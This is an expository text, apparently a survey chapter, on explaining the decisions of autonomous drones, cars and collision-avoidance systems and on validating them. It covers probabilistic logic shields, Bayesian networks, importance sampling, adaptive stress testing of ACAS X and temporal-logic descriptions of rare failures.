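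Suppose a drone's best action has a 0.9 probability of making a delivery worth 100, a 0.5 probability of a quiet flight worth 10, and a 0.8 probability of a battery saving worth 5. Failing to achieve a goal earns nothing, so the action's expected value is 90 + 5 + 4 = 99. If the next best action is worth 80, "this action has a 90% chance of making the delivery" is a sufficient explanation, because the delivery alone contributes 90. If the next best action is worth 93, the delivery alone is not enough, so the explanation also mentions the quiet flight, which raises the contribution of the goals mentioned to 95.

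Khan and colleagues applied this to a system that reminds people with dementia how to wash their hands, with explanations meant for carers. Across 382 randomly chosen situations, no explanation needed more than 6 of the 19 possible terms. Explanations tended to be longer when the second-best action was almost as good.

They also showed course recommendations to 37 computer science students, who each rated three automatic explanations. In 59% of cases, the students said they understood the explanation without further information. They initially disagreed with the recommendation in 26 of the 111 cases, and the explanation changed their minds in nine. Most of the remaining disagreements were about things the MDP left out, such as the student's interests, so no explanation of that MDP could have resolved them.

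A sufficient explanation exists only for the best action according to the model. If a neural policy chooses a worse one, no list of reasons will be enough to justify it. Failure to find a sufficient explanation is therefore a useful check on the policy, although it can also mean that the model omits something important.

In *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020) explain a whole plan by comparing it with alternatives. Their robot crosses a building and tries to save time, avoid collisions and keep out of private areas. For each goal, the software looks for a plan that does better than the chosen one on that goal and is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other plan improves on it in one respect without being worse in another. It then uses a template to state what the alternative would gain and lose, and that the gains are not worth the losses.

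*Model-Based Explanation for Automated Decision Making* (Garlan, 2021) describes a robot that chooses between two corridors. One takes two minutes and has a 0.05 probability of collision, while the other takes one minute and has a 0.2 probability. The robot takes the slower corridor, accepting an extra minute to lower the probability of collision by 0.15. If it minimizes the sum of travel time and a collision penalty weighted by probability, it must treat a collision as worse than a delay of about 6.7 minutes (1 ÷ 0.15). Explaining the decision this way shows users how the robot weighs collisions against delay, so they can dispute that weighting if they disagree with it.

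Users can also ask why the robot did not do something else. Garlan describes turning the question into a constraint, computing the best plan that satisfies it, and comparing that plan with the robot's own. The comparison predicts what would probably happen under the other plan, but explaining an accident requires working out what would have happened in that particular run if the robot had acted differently.

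Sukkerd and colleagues tested their explanations on 99 people recruited online. Each participant received a set of priorities, such as a dollar cost per second of travel, and judged whether the robot's plan was the best one for those priorities. Everyone saw the plan and its expected results, but only about half also saw the comparison with alternatives.

The comparison made the odds of a correct answer 3.8 times as high (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 7.1). Under the study's statistical model, a typical participant's chance of answering a typical question correctly rose from about 68% to 89% when the robot shared the participant's priorities, and from about 44% to 75% when it did not.

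Garlan reports that participants who did not see the comparison tended to agree with the robot, which is a problem when the robot has the wrong priorities. Participants made more mistakes in those cases but were about as confident in their answers as in other cases.

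## Explaining decisions when perception is uncertain

The risk calculations for shields assumed that the system knows its current state. A car or drone has to infer its state from sensors, and a neural network that detects obstacles usually outputs a probability instead of a yes or no. A probabilistic logic program combines these probabilities with written rules, so a reader can see which rules led to a decision and how much each uncertain fact contributed.

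### Rules with probabilities attached

Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, give the example of a car that may have an obstacle in front of it. The relevant part of their program amounts to three statements:

- There is an obstacle ahead, with probability 0.8.
- If the car accelerates and there is an obstacle ahead, it crashes with probability 0.9.
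- The car is safe if it does not crash.

The first probability comes from a neural network and the other statements from an engineer. If the car accelerates, there are three possibilities: it hits an obstacle (0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72), it avoids an obstacle (0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08), or there is no obstacle (0.2). The risk of accelerating is therefore 0.72, and the probability of staying safe is 0.28.

The shields described earlier block an action if its risk is above a limit. Yang and colleagues instead make each action less likely the riskier it is. If the original policy π chooses action *a* in state *s* with probability π(*a* | *s*), the new policy chooses it with probability

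$$\pi^{+}(a \mid s) = \frac{P(\text{safe} \mid s,a)\;\pi(a \mid s)}{\sum_{a'} P(\text{safe} \mid s,a')\;\pi(a' \mid s)}$$

Suppose the original policy accelerates or brakes with probability 0.5 each, and braking is always safe. The numerators are 0.5 × 0.28 = 0.14 for accelerating and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for braking. Dividing each by their sum, 0.64, gives a probability of about 0.22 for accelerating and 0.78 for braking. The risk of a crash falls from 0.36 to 0.16.

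Yang and colleagues prove that this never makes a policy less safe, as measured by the program. But the improvement can be small. If the original policy accelerates with probability 0.99, the new one still does so with probability 0.97, and the risk falls only from 0.71 to 0.69. So they also penalise unsafe policies during training.

The rules that applied can serve as the explanation: "The car became less likely to accelerate because there was probably an obstacle ahead (0.8), and accelerating towards an obstacle usually causes a crash (0.9)." An engineer can check the first number against labelled camera images and the second against simulations. The engineer can also use the program to answer what-if questions. If the probability of an obstacle had been 0.1, the risk of a crash from accelerating would have been 0.09, and the car would have accelerated with probability 0.48.

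Like the decision trees for shields, the rules do not explain the original policy's preferences. If the car accelerates, chance is also part of the reason.

Yang and colleagues compared their method with a shield that rounds each sensor reading to 0 or 1 and rejects unsafe actions. They tested both on two versions each of three simulated games and scored violations from 0 to 1. With noisy sensors, their method averaged about 0.33 and the rounding shield 0.55. The difference probably has more to do with how the two methods train the policy than with rounding, which they conclude is harmful. The rounding shield averaged 0.58 even with perfect sensors, where rounding loses no information.

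### Flight rules on an uncertain map

Kohaut, Flade and colleagues (2023), in *Mission Design for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles using Hybrid Probabilistic Logic Programs*, use such programs to decide where a drone may fly. Their system, Probabilistic Mission Design (ProMis), calculates the probability that a drone would satisfy every rule at each point on a map. In their main example, the drone must meet three conditions:

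- It is over a park, or within 15 metres of a primary road, 10 metres of a secondary road or 5 metres of a tertiary road.
- It is registered, weighs less than 25 kilograms and is close enough for the operator to see it. The limit is 500 metres in clear weather and 250 metres in fog, which has a probability of 0.1.
- It has enough charge to reach the point and return to the operator.

The map comes from OpenStreetMap, which volunteers maintain, so roads and parks may be slightly out of place. ProMis generates many copies of the map with the features shifted at random and counts how often a given point falls inside a park.

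Suppose a point is 225 metres from the operator and has a 0.9 probability of being over a park, with no road nearby. The operator can see the drone at that distance even in fog. In the example program, the battery starts with an average charge of 90 and loses an average of 0.2 per metre. The 450-metre round trip would use 90 on average, so the drone has a 50% chance of getting back. The probability of satisfying all the rules is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and the battery lowers it the most.

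Kohaut and colleagues applied ProMis to a park, a bay, a road junction and a railway. These examples show that the rules are easy to adapt, but nobody checked the accuracy of the probabilities against real flights.

*Towards Probabilistic Clearance, Explanation and Optimization* (Kohaut, Flade and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to whole routes. The software averages the probability of breaking a rule over the points on a route and refuses clearance if the average is too high. To explain a refusal, it changes settings such as the pilot's licence or the time of day, finds the best route for each combination, and reports how the result changes.

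In one example, the software refused a daytime flight by a pilot with a standard licence. A special licence would have made the flight acceptable, while flying at night with the standard licence would have left no valid route. From this, the operator can learn what to change, but not which part of the route caused the problem.

A low average can also hide a dangerous stretch. If 99 points each have a 1% probability of a violation and one has a 90% probability, the average is only 1.9%. Kohaut and colleagues therefore suggest a second threshold to exclude individual points.

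### Allowing for the drone's own errors

ProMis allows for errors in the map but assumes that the drone flies exactly where it should. In *The Constitutional Controller*, Kohaut, Divo and colleagues (2025) add a model of the drone's position errors, which they call self-doubt. They tested it indoors on a miniature drone that had to follow three rules: never fly over red blocks, stay more than 10 centimetres from yellow ones, and fly slower than 0.8 metres per second over green ones.

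They estimated self-doubt in three steps:

1. They flew the drone along test paths, such as a figure of eight, and recorded how far it strayed from its intended position.
2. They trained a neural network on these recordings. For a given speed, heading and controller setting, it outputs a probability distribution over position errors.
3. For each planned position, the software draws many possible actual positions from this distribution and averages the probability of following the rules.

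Suppose the drone plans to pass 20 centimetres from a yellow block, so it breaks the rule if it drifts 10 centimetres towards the block. If such drift happens 1% of the time at low speed and 30% at high speed, the probability of compliance is 0.99 at low speed and 0.7 at high speed. The planner weighs this probability against travel time, and may choose a longer route when the drone has to fly fast. The explanation would be that the short route had a 30% chance of taking the drone too close to the yellow block.

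The drone made 15 flights at each of three speeds. With ProMis, which used the same rules but did not model the drone's uncertainty, it crashed in 11 of the 15 flights at the highest speed, 1 metre per second. With the Constitutional Controller, it never crashed. When the controller could also choose the speed, the drone flew fast, slowed down for the green blocks and then sped up again.

Fifteen flights without a crash at that speed are still compatible with a crash rate of up to 18%. Kohaut and colleagues also did not test a simpler solution, such as a wider safety margin at high speed. At 0.5 metres per second, ProMis completed every flight despite taking a riskier route than the Constitutional Controller, so the best balance between caution and speed depends on weights that engineers have to choose.

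The network that estimates self-doubt is itself hard to read. But it predicts something measurable, so engineers can check its predictions against new flights.

### Choosing where to make a forced landing

The rule list for a failing drone requires an emergency landing in some situations but does not specify how to compare possible sites. In *Landing site selection during UAS forced landings using decision making Bayesian networks*, Coombes, Chen and Render use a Bayesian network to compare sites for an aircraft whose engine has failed. A Bayesian network is a diagram whose arrows show which variables directly affect which others. Each variable has a table giving its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that affect it.

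The network estimates the probability of a safe landing from the wind, obstacles, surface, field length, room for error on the approach and nearby alternatives. It then combines this probability with how easily the aircraft can reach the field and whether people or property are close to it. The table shows the network's probability that a field is suitable.

| People or property | Landing | Easy to reach | Medium | Marginal |
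|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far away | Safe | 1 | 0.9375 | 0.8125 |
| Far away | Crash | 0.625 | 0.5625 | 0.4375 |
| Close | Safe | 0.5625 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Close | Crash | 0.1875 | 0.125 | 0 |

If two fields are equally easy to reach, a crash far from people scores higher than a safe landing close to people. But the safe landing scores higher (0.5625 against 0.4375) if its field is easy to reach and the other is marginal. In the table, being close to people lowers the score by 0.4375, not much more than the 0.375 for a crash, although Coombes and colleagues write that the risk to people has a much higher weight than the survival of the aircraft. Anyone who disagrees with these priorities can see exactly which numbers to change.

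Coombes and colleagues simulated a light aircraft whose engine failed 400 metres above the ground near Nottingham, with 14 fields to choose from. They used the network to reason backwards from the assumption that a field is suitable to the probability that it is each of the 14. Field 13 had the highest probability, 0.1445, followed by field 8 with 0.122. Field 8 had better wind but a 30% chance of many obstacles. If the aircraft flew closer and confirmed that there were few obstacles, field 8 would become the best choice.

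When every field starts out equally likely, the backward calculation divides each field's suitability by the total for all fields. The result for field 13, 0.1445, is easy to misread as a 14% chance that the field is suitable. That chance is actually 77%, so an explanation for a pilot should use that figure.

The backward calculation ran four times a second, and the forward one, which works out each field's suitability separately, ran once a second. Coombes and colleagues say that both choose the same field, but their forward results rank field 8 first, at 78%. This figure apparently leaves out the uncertainty about obstacles.

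Backward reasoning can also find the cause of a fault. *Survey of Bayesian Network Applications to Intelligent Autonomous Vehicles (IAVs)* (Díaz de León Torres, Molina and Campoy, 2019) describes a network that monitors an aircraft's software. If the aircraft starts to oscillate, the cause could be the pilot's inputs or an almost full file system that delays control messages. Suppose the pilot's inputs are initially twice as likely as the file system to be the cause, but the monitor then detects a long message queue, which is nine times as likely if the file system is the cause. The odds become 9 to 2 in favour of the file system, a probability of 82%.

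### Badly calibrated probabilities

A detector is well calibrated if, for example, an obstacle is present in 80% of the cases where it outputs 0.8. Suppose a network outputs 0.05 in situations where an obstacle is present 30% of the time. The driving program would calculate the risk of accelerating as 0.045 instead of 0.27, and inspecting the rules would not reveal the error. Yang and colleagues report that their detectors were more than 99% accurate, but they measured this on only 100 images, and accuracy is not the same as calibration. *Probabilistic Mission Design for Neuro-Symbolic Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2025) acknowledges that ProMis needs data on the uncertainty of its inputs.

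In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) use labelled data to estimate a confidence interval for each of a detector's error rates. Their shield tracks every belief about the current state that is consistent with these intervals and the observations so far, and allows an action only if that action is sufficiently likely to be safe under all of them.

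Suppose a detector missed 5 of 100 obstacles and raised 10 false alarms in 100 clear scenes. Obstacles are present half the time, and the detector now reports that the road is clear. If the measured error rates are exact, the probability of an obstacle is 5.3% and the risk of crashing if the car accelerates is 4.7%. Using 95% intervals for the two error rates gives a risk between 1.5% and 11%. If the risk limit is 5%, a shield that uses the single estimate allows the car to accelerate, while a cautious one that uses the upper end of the range does not.

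In four simulated tasks, this approach and its variants were safer than earlier shields. The guarantee applies only if the true error rates lie within the intervals, and intervals based on images from clear days may be wrong in fog. The method also assumes an exact model of how actions change the state. The version with the guarantee was too slow for the largest tasks, and a faster version based on sampling lacks the guarantee.

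### Facts that are not independent

The driving program treats uncertain facts as independent unless a rule connects them. Suppose a car has two cameras that each miss 10% of obstacles. If their errors are independent, both miss the same obstacle 1% of the time. If they always fail together because the sun is low, both miss it 10% of the time. An engineer can correct the program's 1% estimate by adding low sun as a separate fact that affects both cameras, but has to know about the problem first.

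Repeated observations by one camera create a similar problem. Pinkovich, Matalon and colleagues (2022), in *Finding a Landing Site on an Urban Area*, consider a drone that looks at the same patch of ground several times as it descends. If it mistakes a flat roof for a pavement once, it may well do so again. In their model, the probability that the next look gives a positive result is

$$(1-\theta)\,K + \theta\,\frac{S}{n}$$

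where *K* is the patch's fitness for landing, *S* is the number of positive results in the *n* looks so far, and θ is how strongly a new result depends on earlier ones.

Suppose the drone must tell a good patch (*K* = 0.9) from a doubtful one (*K* = 0.5), and four looks are all positive. If the looks are independent (θ = 0), this result is 10.5 times as likely for the good patch as for the doubtful one. With θ = 0.8, it is only 2.3 times as likely. Explaining the decision as if the looks were independent would then greatly overstate the case for landing. Someone still has to choose θ, and Pinkovich and colleagues report only preliminary simulator results.

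### Missing rules

The driving program treats the car as safe if it does not crash, so it counts any danger without a rule as safe. In the racing game that Yang and colleagues used, the rules cover grass near the car but not the car's speed. With perfect sensors, the shield that rejects actions had an average violation score of 0.76, worse than the 0.58 for a policy with no shield. Their method scored 0.19, because the policy could learn from experience what the rules left out. The car drove more safely, but an explanation based on the rules would still not mention speed.

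ProMis can use a language model to turn instructions in ordinary language into rules, which makes rules easier to add. *Probabilistic Mission Design for Neuro-Symbolic Unmanned Aircraft Systems* suggests that the operator and the language model could refine these rules together. Doing so doesn't help with dangers that neither identifies, and Díaz de León Torres and colleagues list unexpected failures as an open problem for Bayesian networks too.

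### The cost of inference

The driving program looks only one step ahead. Yang and colleagues tested longer horizons in a version of Pac-Man, where the program has to consider every way the ghosts could move. The software first converts the program into an arithmetic formula, whose size largely determines how long each calculation takes.

| Steps ahead | Size of formula | Time per calculation | Violation score |
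|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 116 | 0.01 s | 0.82 |
| 2 | 1,073 | 0.08 s | 0.65 |
| 3 | 8,246 | 0.66 s | 0.57 |
| 4 | 373,676 | 27.39 s | not reported |

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) avoids this growth by learning how safe whole manoeuvres are, such as driving to the next junction. The rules still assess each step, and a neural network learns from experience how likely the system is to complete the manoeuvre safely. On the larger of two simulated city maps, the method reduced violations by 87% compared with an unshielded policy that chose among the same manoeuvres. When the network was trained beforehand, there were almost no violations.

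But the network outputs a single number, such as a 60% chance of completing the manoeuvre safely. This number does not show which rule the car would probably break, or where. Ascari and colleagues also assumed correct rules and perfect sensors, so their results do not show how the method copes with uncertain perception.

*Right in Time* (Kohaut, Flade and colleagues, 2026) speeds up ProMis by storing intermediate results and recalculating only those affected by new data. When a drone moves, for example, the software does not recalculate the distance to every hospital. On a simulated map of New York, this method updated the probabilities about ten times a second, while the original took 42 seconds per update. The simulated drone, flying at 100 kilometres an hour, would cover more than a kilometre in 42 seconds.

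The faster method gives the same kind of rule-based explanation, but very large sets of rules can still take a long time to prepare. It also calculates probabilities only at fixed points, which were about 40 metres apart in the New York test. One of the rules permits flights within 15 metres of certain roads, so the map could miss narrow strips where the drone is allowed to fly.

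## Finding rare failures and describing them in logic

The risk calculations described so far need a model that a program can analyse directly. Many controllers run only inside a large simulator, so engineers have to estimate risk by running it repeatedly and counting the failures. If a share *p* of runs fail, the typical relative error after *n* independent runs is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}$$

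Since *np* is the expected number of failures, an error of 10% requires about 100 failures. If one run in a million fails, that takes 100 million runs, or more than three years on one processor at a second per run. Mid-air collisions of jet transports are rarer still, at about one per 650 million flight hours according to Katz and colleagues.

### Getting more failures from fewer runs

Importance sampling makes failures more common in the simulator, then corrects for this by weighting each failing run *x* by *p(x)/q(x)*. Here *p(x)* is the real probability of the run and *q(x)* is its probability in the altered simulator.

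Suppose a drone crashes only if three independent sensors all fail during a flight, each with probability 0.01. The probability of a crash is 0.01³, or one in a million. An engineer instead simulates flights where each sensor fails half the time, so one flight in eight crashes. To correct for the higher failure rate, she gives each crash a weight of (0.01/0.5)³ = 0.000008 and every other flight a weight of zero. The expected weight per flight is an eighth of 0.000008, or one in a million, which matches the true crash probability. About 700 of these simulated flights are enough to estimate that probability with an error of 10%.

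The engineer has to know which causes of failure to make more common. Suppose the drone also crashes because of a software fault that occurs once in 100,000 flights. The 700 runs would almost certainly not include it, and the estimate would be 11 times too low. Lipkis and Agogino, in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, warn that such shortcuts build experts' expectations into a test that should be independent of them. Their method uses reinforcement learning to find disturbances that lead to failure, and then samples around those.

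Long runs are also difficult because a run's weight is the product of one factor per time step. Over 100 steps, factors between 0.8 and 1.25 can produce weights from 0.0000000002 to 5 billion, so a few runs may dominate the estimate. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) address this problem by letting the altered probabilities depend on the system's current state, in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*.

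Splitting keeps the original probabilities and estimates the chance of failure in stages. Suppose one flight in ten passes within 60 metres of a building, a tenth of those pass within 50 metres, and so on through six stages to a collision. The engineer keeps the flights that came within 60 metres, copies each from that moment, continues the copies with new random disturbances, and repeats this at each later stage. Multiplying the six fractions gives a collision probability of one in a million. In the ideal case, this estimate takes about 32,000 runs for an error of 10%. Splitting works only if failures develop through near misses that the engineer can measure.

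### Adaptive stress testing

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three tasks: finding any failure (falsification), finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. Falsification alone may produce little of use, because some failure is nearly always possible. For example, an oncoming car can always swerve across the road at the last moment.

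Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, treat the test itself as an MDP in which the "actions" are disturbances, such as gusts of wind, sensor errors or the movements of other vehicles. The controller under test is part of the simulator, and the search needs no access to its workings. At each time step, the search algorithm picks a disturbance *x* in state *s*, the simulator advances, and the algorithm receives a reward:

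$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure} \\ -d & \text{if the run ends without one} \\ \log p(x \mid s) & \text{at every earlier step} \end{cases}$$

*R<sub>E</sub>* is a fixed bonus and *d* is the miss distance, which measures how close the run came to a failure. The miss distance guides the search before it has found any failures. The logarithms steer the search towards likely disturbances, because adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities. Suppose a pedestrian can walk into a car's path by making either two unusual moves with probability 0.01 each or one with probability 0.001. The unusual moves contribute −9.2 in the first case and −6.9 in the second, so the single move scores higher.

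Lee and colleagues use Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of disturbance sequences. Each round has four steps:

1. Starting from the beginning of the encounter, follow the branches that have earned high rewards so far, with a bonus for those that the search has rarely tried. Now and then, add a new random disturbance as a branch.
2. On reaching a point that is not yet in the tree, add it.
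3. Continue with random disturbances until the run ends.
4. Update the average reward of every branch used, and store the run if it is the best so far.

The aviation regulator supplied ACAS X as compiled software with a hidden internal state, so the search could not save a situation and return to it. Instead, the search chose the seeds of the simulator's random number generator. The same seeds always produce the same encounter, so engineers can replay any failure exactly.

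*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) points out that the probability of the most likely failure is an upper limit on the probability of any other single failure. It does not limit their total probability, because a million slightly less likely failures can add up. The search may also settle on a failure that is more likely than those nearby but not the most likely overall.

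### Near mid-air collisions with ACAS X

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X and counted near mid-air collisions (passes within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically). All the aircraft carried the same collision avoidance system, and their sensors had no noise. The simulated pilots always complied with a first advisory after five seconds and with later ones after three. The search controlled how they flew when they were not following an advisory.

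The search found a near-collision in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters, whose starting positions were based on US radar data, and in 25 of 100 encounters where three aircraft converged on one point. The search was designed to cause failures, so these are not failure rates. Ordinary random simulation found no near-collisions in two-aircraft encounters given the same computing time.

Lee and colleagues sorted the two-aircraft cases by hand. In several, the aircraft crossed in altitude after the system had issued an advisory but before the pilot responded. The pilot, now below the other aircraft, then began to climb, and the system reversed its advisory too late. Other cases involved very fast turns, sudden vertical manoeuvres just before the aircraft passed, or pilots who first flew against the advisory. Most combined several of these factors.

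The most useful finding came from the encounters with three aircraft. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs by sending messages about which will climb and which will descend. An aircraft that receives conflicting messages from the other two stays level while they move around it. In some encounters all three received conflicting messages, so none moved out of the way. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it for both ACAS X and TCAS.

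To compare the two systems, Lee and colleagues ran them in parallel simulators with the same seeds and rewarded near-collisions that occurred with one system but not the other. They searched 2,700 starting situations in each direction and kept the ten best runs from each.

| Near-collision with | But not with | Runs found | Starting situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS X | TCAS | 28 | 10 |
| TCAS | ACAS X | 39 | 22 |

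In one of the 28 runs, two aircraft were approaching each other, one climbing and the other descending, at more than 70 feet a second. ACAS X issued advisories for both to level off, but they could not do so before they crossed in altitude. It then issued stronger advisories in the same directions as the first ones, which brought the aircraft back together. With TCAS in the same encounter, there was no advisory and the aircraft passed safely. In two other runs, TCAS would have prevented the near-collision by alerting earlier. These failures are a drawback of ACAS X's design, which delays alerts to avoid unnecessary ones.

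The counts are weak evidence about which system is safer, because runs from the same starting situation can be nearly identical. Random simulation provides much better evidence. On three sets of encounters, the largest with 75 million, the probability of near-collision was 17 to 54% lower with ACAS X than with TCAS. The stress test adds examples of how each system fails where the other does not.

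Lee and colleagues give a probability density for each example, such as 5.3 × 10<sup>−18</sup>. The density can help rank runs within the same model, but it is not the chance that the encounter will happen.

### Measuring the distance to a failure

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a form of temporal logic for quantities that vary over time, such as distance or speed. It combines comparisons like "distance > 2" with "and", "or", "not", "always" and "eventually", and it can limit them to a period, such as the first ten seconds. In the survey by Corso and colleagues, the absence of a near mid-air collision becomes

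$$\Box\,\neg\,(d_h < 500 \,\wedge\, d_v < 100)$$

In words, it is always the case that the horizontal and vertical distances are not both below their limits.

Each STL statement also has a robustness score, which measures by how much a run satisfies or violates it. For "distance > 2", the score at each moment is the distance minus 2. "Always" takes the lowest score over time and "eventually" the highest. "And" takes the lower of two scores, "or" takes the higher, and "not" reverses the sign.

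For the statement "distance is always above 2", a run with distances 5, 3 and 1.5 has scores of 3, 1 and −0.5. The robustness is the lowest of these, −0.5, so the run violates the statement. If the last distance had been 2.1, the robustness would have been 0.1 and the run would have narrowly satisfied the statement.

A search can use this score in place of a miss distance, but combining quantities with different ranges causes problems. Suppose two aircraft are 3,000 feet apart horizontally and 150 feet apart vertically, giving a horizontal margin of 2,500 feet and a vertical margin of 50. Either margin is enough to prevent a near-collision, so the score is the larger one, 2,500, and small changes in altitude do not affect it. Corso and colleagues mention rescaling the quantities as a remedy, but this requires knowing their ranges in advance.

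Innes and Ramamoorthy (2024), in *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations*, use robustness to define the stages for splitting. They simulated a car changing lanes on a motorway, with random errors in how it detected other vehicles. Starting with 250 runs, they repeatedly discarded the 25 with the highest robustness and replaced them with copies of the remaining runs, restarted from the moment those runs fell below the current threshold. They compared this method with 250 ordinary runs and with importance sampling, in which a neural network learned which detection errors to make more common. The first column of figures gives the reference values, which come from 100,000 ordinary runs.

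| Traffic rule | Reference | 250 ordinary runs | Learned importance sampling | Splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 0.91% | 1.2% | 0.0007% | 0.88% |
| Do not brake unnecessarily | 0.20% | 0 | almost 0 | 0.15% |
| Do not hold up traffic | 0.36% | 0 | almost 0 | 0.47% |
| Do not drive faster than traffic on the left | 0.0048% | 0 | 0 | 0.035% |

Splitting gave the closest estimates for the first three rules. For the rarest violation, its estimate was about seven times too high, although the reference value is rough because it is based on only about five failures. The comparison with 250 ordinary runs is unfairly favorable to splitting because it used more runs, roughly 1,700 for the second rule, many of them partial. The same number of ordinary runs would have had a typical error of about 0.11 percentage points, while Innes and Ramamoorthy report a spread of 0.21 for splitting.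 Splitting should have a clear advantage only for much rarer events.

For the third rule, the importance sampler produced more failures as it learned, but its estimate of their probability fell. Innes and Ramamoorthy suggest that it had concentrated on a small set of unlikely failures. An engineer who read only those runs would have been misled about how the car usually fails.

### Searching for a description

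A recorded failure can contain thousands of numbers, most of which have nothing to do with the failure. Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Interpretable Safety Validation for Autonomous Vehicles*, therefore search for an STL statement about the disturbances that makes a failure likely. Their method works as follows:

1. Generate 1,000 random STL statements.
2. For each statement, simulate runs that satisfy it. Everything the statement leaves open varies with its usual probability.
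3. Score each statement by the average probability of its runs, counting runs without a failure as zero.
4. Keep good statements, combine parts of them and change other parts at random.
5. Repeat for 30 generations and return the best statement.

The test simulated a car turning left across the path of an oncoming car. In each 0.18-second step, the oncoming car could brake, accelerate, switch its turn signal on or off, or change whether it would turn. The importance sampling used for comparison made all these disturbances equally likely.

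| Oncoming car at the start | Description found | Runs that fail if it holds | Runs that fail with importance sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 m away, 10 m/s | It accelerates hard in the first two steps | 96.8% | 0.8% |
| 29 m away, 20 m/s | It switches its turn signal in the first step | 99.4% | misprinted |
| 43 m away, 29 m/s | It signals or brakes hard in the first two steps | 16.4% | 0.18% |

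In the second description, the oncoming car signals a turn but drives straight on. The car under test fails because it relies on the signal and turns in front of the oncoming car.

A high failure rate does not mean that the failure is likely to happen. The probability of failure is at least

$$P(\text{description holds}) \times P(\text{failure, if it holds})$$

In the model, hard acceleration has a probability of 0.001 in each step, so the first description holds about once in a million runs. Switching the signal in the first step has the same probability, so the second description holds about once in a thousand runs. The second failure is about a thousand times as likely, given its starting position, but the paper's likelihood score, which averages the probabilities of the disturbances, is similar for both (0.78 and 0.82).

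Corso and Kochenderfer also simulated a pedestrian crossing the road in front of a car. Every run that followed the descriptions they found ended in a collision, compared with 13% and 8% of runs under importance sampling with doubled variation. But these descriptions fix the pedestrian's acceleration at exact values throughout, such as 0.019 metres per second squared in one direction and −0.026 in the other. They come closer to specifying a single collision than to describing a group of collisions, so an engineer would learn more from a range of values.

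### Sorting near-collisions into readable groups

Engineers who already have many recorded failures can look for what the failures have in common. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretable Categorization of Heterogeneous Time Series Data*, did this for 10,000 simulated encounters, including 863 near mid-air collisions, from stress tests of an ACAS X prototype. Each encounter had 77 quantities recorded once a second for 50 seconds.

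The grammar-based decision trees in this study test statements in temporal logic, such as "at some point, an advisory is active and the pilot is responding". An ordinary decision tree would treat the vertical rates at second 20 and second 21 as unrelated quantities, so the same manoeuvre a second later could end up in a different branch. A grammar, which is a set of rules for building the statements, excludes meaningless ones, such as a comparison between a heading and a vertical rate.

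At each branching point, genetic programming looks for the statement that minimises

$$w_1 \times \text{impurity} + w_2 \times \text{length}$$

Impurity measures how mixed near-collisions and safe encounters are on each side of the test. The weights *w*<sub>1</sub> and *w*<sub>2</sub> determine how much accuracy to give up for a shorter statement. The description of a group is the list of test results on the path that leads to it. A table of phrases can turn this list into English automatically.

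One resulting tree had 16 groups, six of them for near-collisions. Lee and colleagues describe three of the six:

- The aircraft keep their vertical separation until one suddenly climbs or descends towards the other, about five seconds before the near-collision. Only two encounters were in this group.
- The aircraft cross in altitude early on, without an advisory, and then turn back towards each other. ACAS X had held back because they seemed to be moving apart.
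- The aircraft cross in altitude while a pilot is still reacting to the first advisory, so following it brings them closer together.

The last group matches a pattern that researchers had found by hand in the ACAS X stress test, which suggests that the grouping is meaningful. The groups also suggest different remedies. Hardly any system could prevent the sudden manoeuvre, but the designers could reconsider how long ACAS X should wait after an early crossing.

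The grammar-based trees classified 95.9% of encounters correctly, compared with 93.8% for ordinary decision trees. Labelling every encounter as safe would be right 91.4% of the time, so both figures are less impressive than they look. The published averages imply that the grammar-based trees caught about 84% of the near-collisions, and that about 28% of the encounters they labelled as near-collisions were safe. A group's description may therefore also match many safe encounters. For each group, engineers should report both the share of matching runs that fail and the share of all failures that match.

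### Recent work on describing failures

The textbook *Algorithms for Validation* (Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, 2026) presents a common framework for explainability, formal methods, monitoring during operation and sampling methods that find failures. Several research papers from the same year combine two or more of these.

*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) starts with a set of situations that engineers believe to be safe and calculates an upper bound on the probability of failure. It learns which part of the set is prone to failure, then draws a share α of its test situations from that part and the rest from normal operation. Because some draws always come from normal operation, no failure can have a weight above 1/(1 − α). With α = 0.5 the limit is 2, so a few unexpected failures cannot dominate the estimate as they can in ordinary importance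 sampling. The paper tests the method on a car's cruise control and on a drone. The part prone to failure can be drawn on a chart for the cruise control, but not for the drone, which has too many variables.

*ProbeAgent* (2026) diagnoses failures of software agents and tests whether its descriptions of them predict new failures. Each description must match some recorded failures and not match certain contrasting ones. The method then creates new tasks that keep the suspected trigger but change the context, and checks whether the failure recurs. The same test would suit the groups of near-collisions, because a description that fits only the encounters used to find it explains little.

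Sometimes people still have to sort the failures themselves. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* (2026) reports 7,899 failures of robots controlled by AI models. Two experts watched videos of 192 of these failures and wrote down why each robot had failed, and one of the researchers turned their notes into a list of failure types. If the 192 were a simple random sample, a type that accounts for 1% of failures would have a 15% chance of not appearing in the sample.

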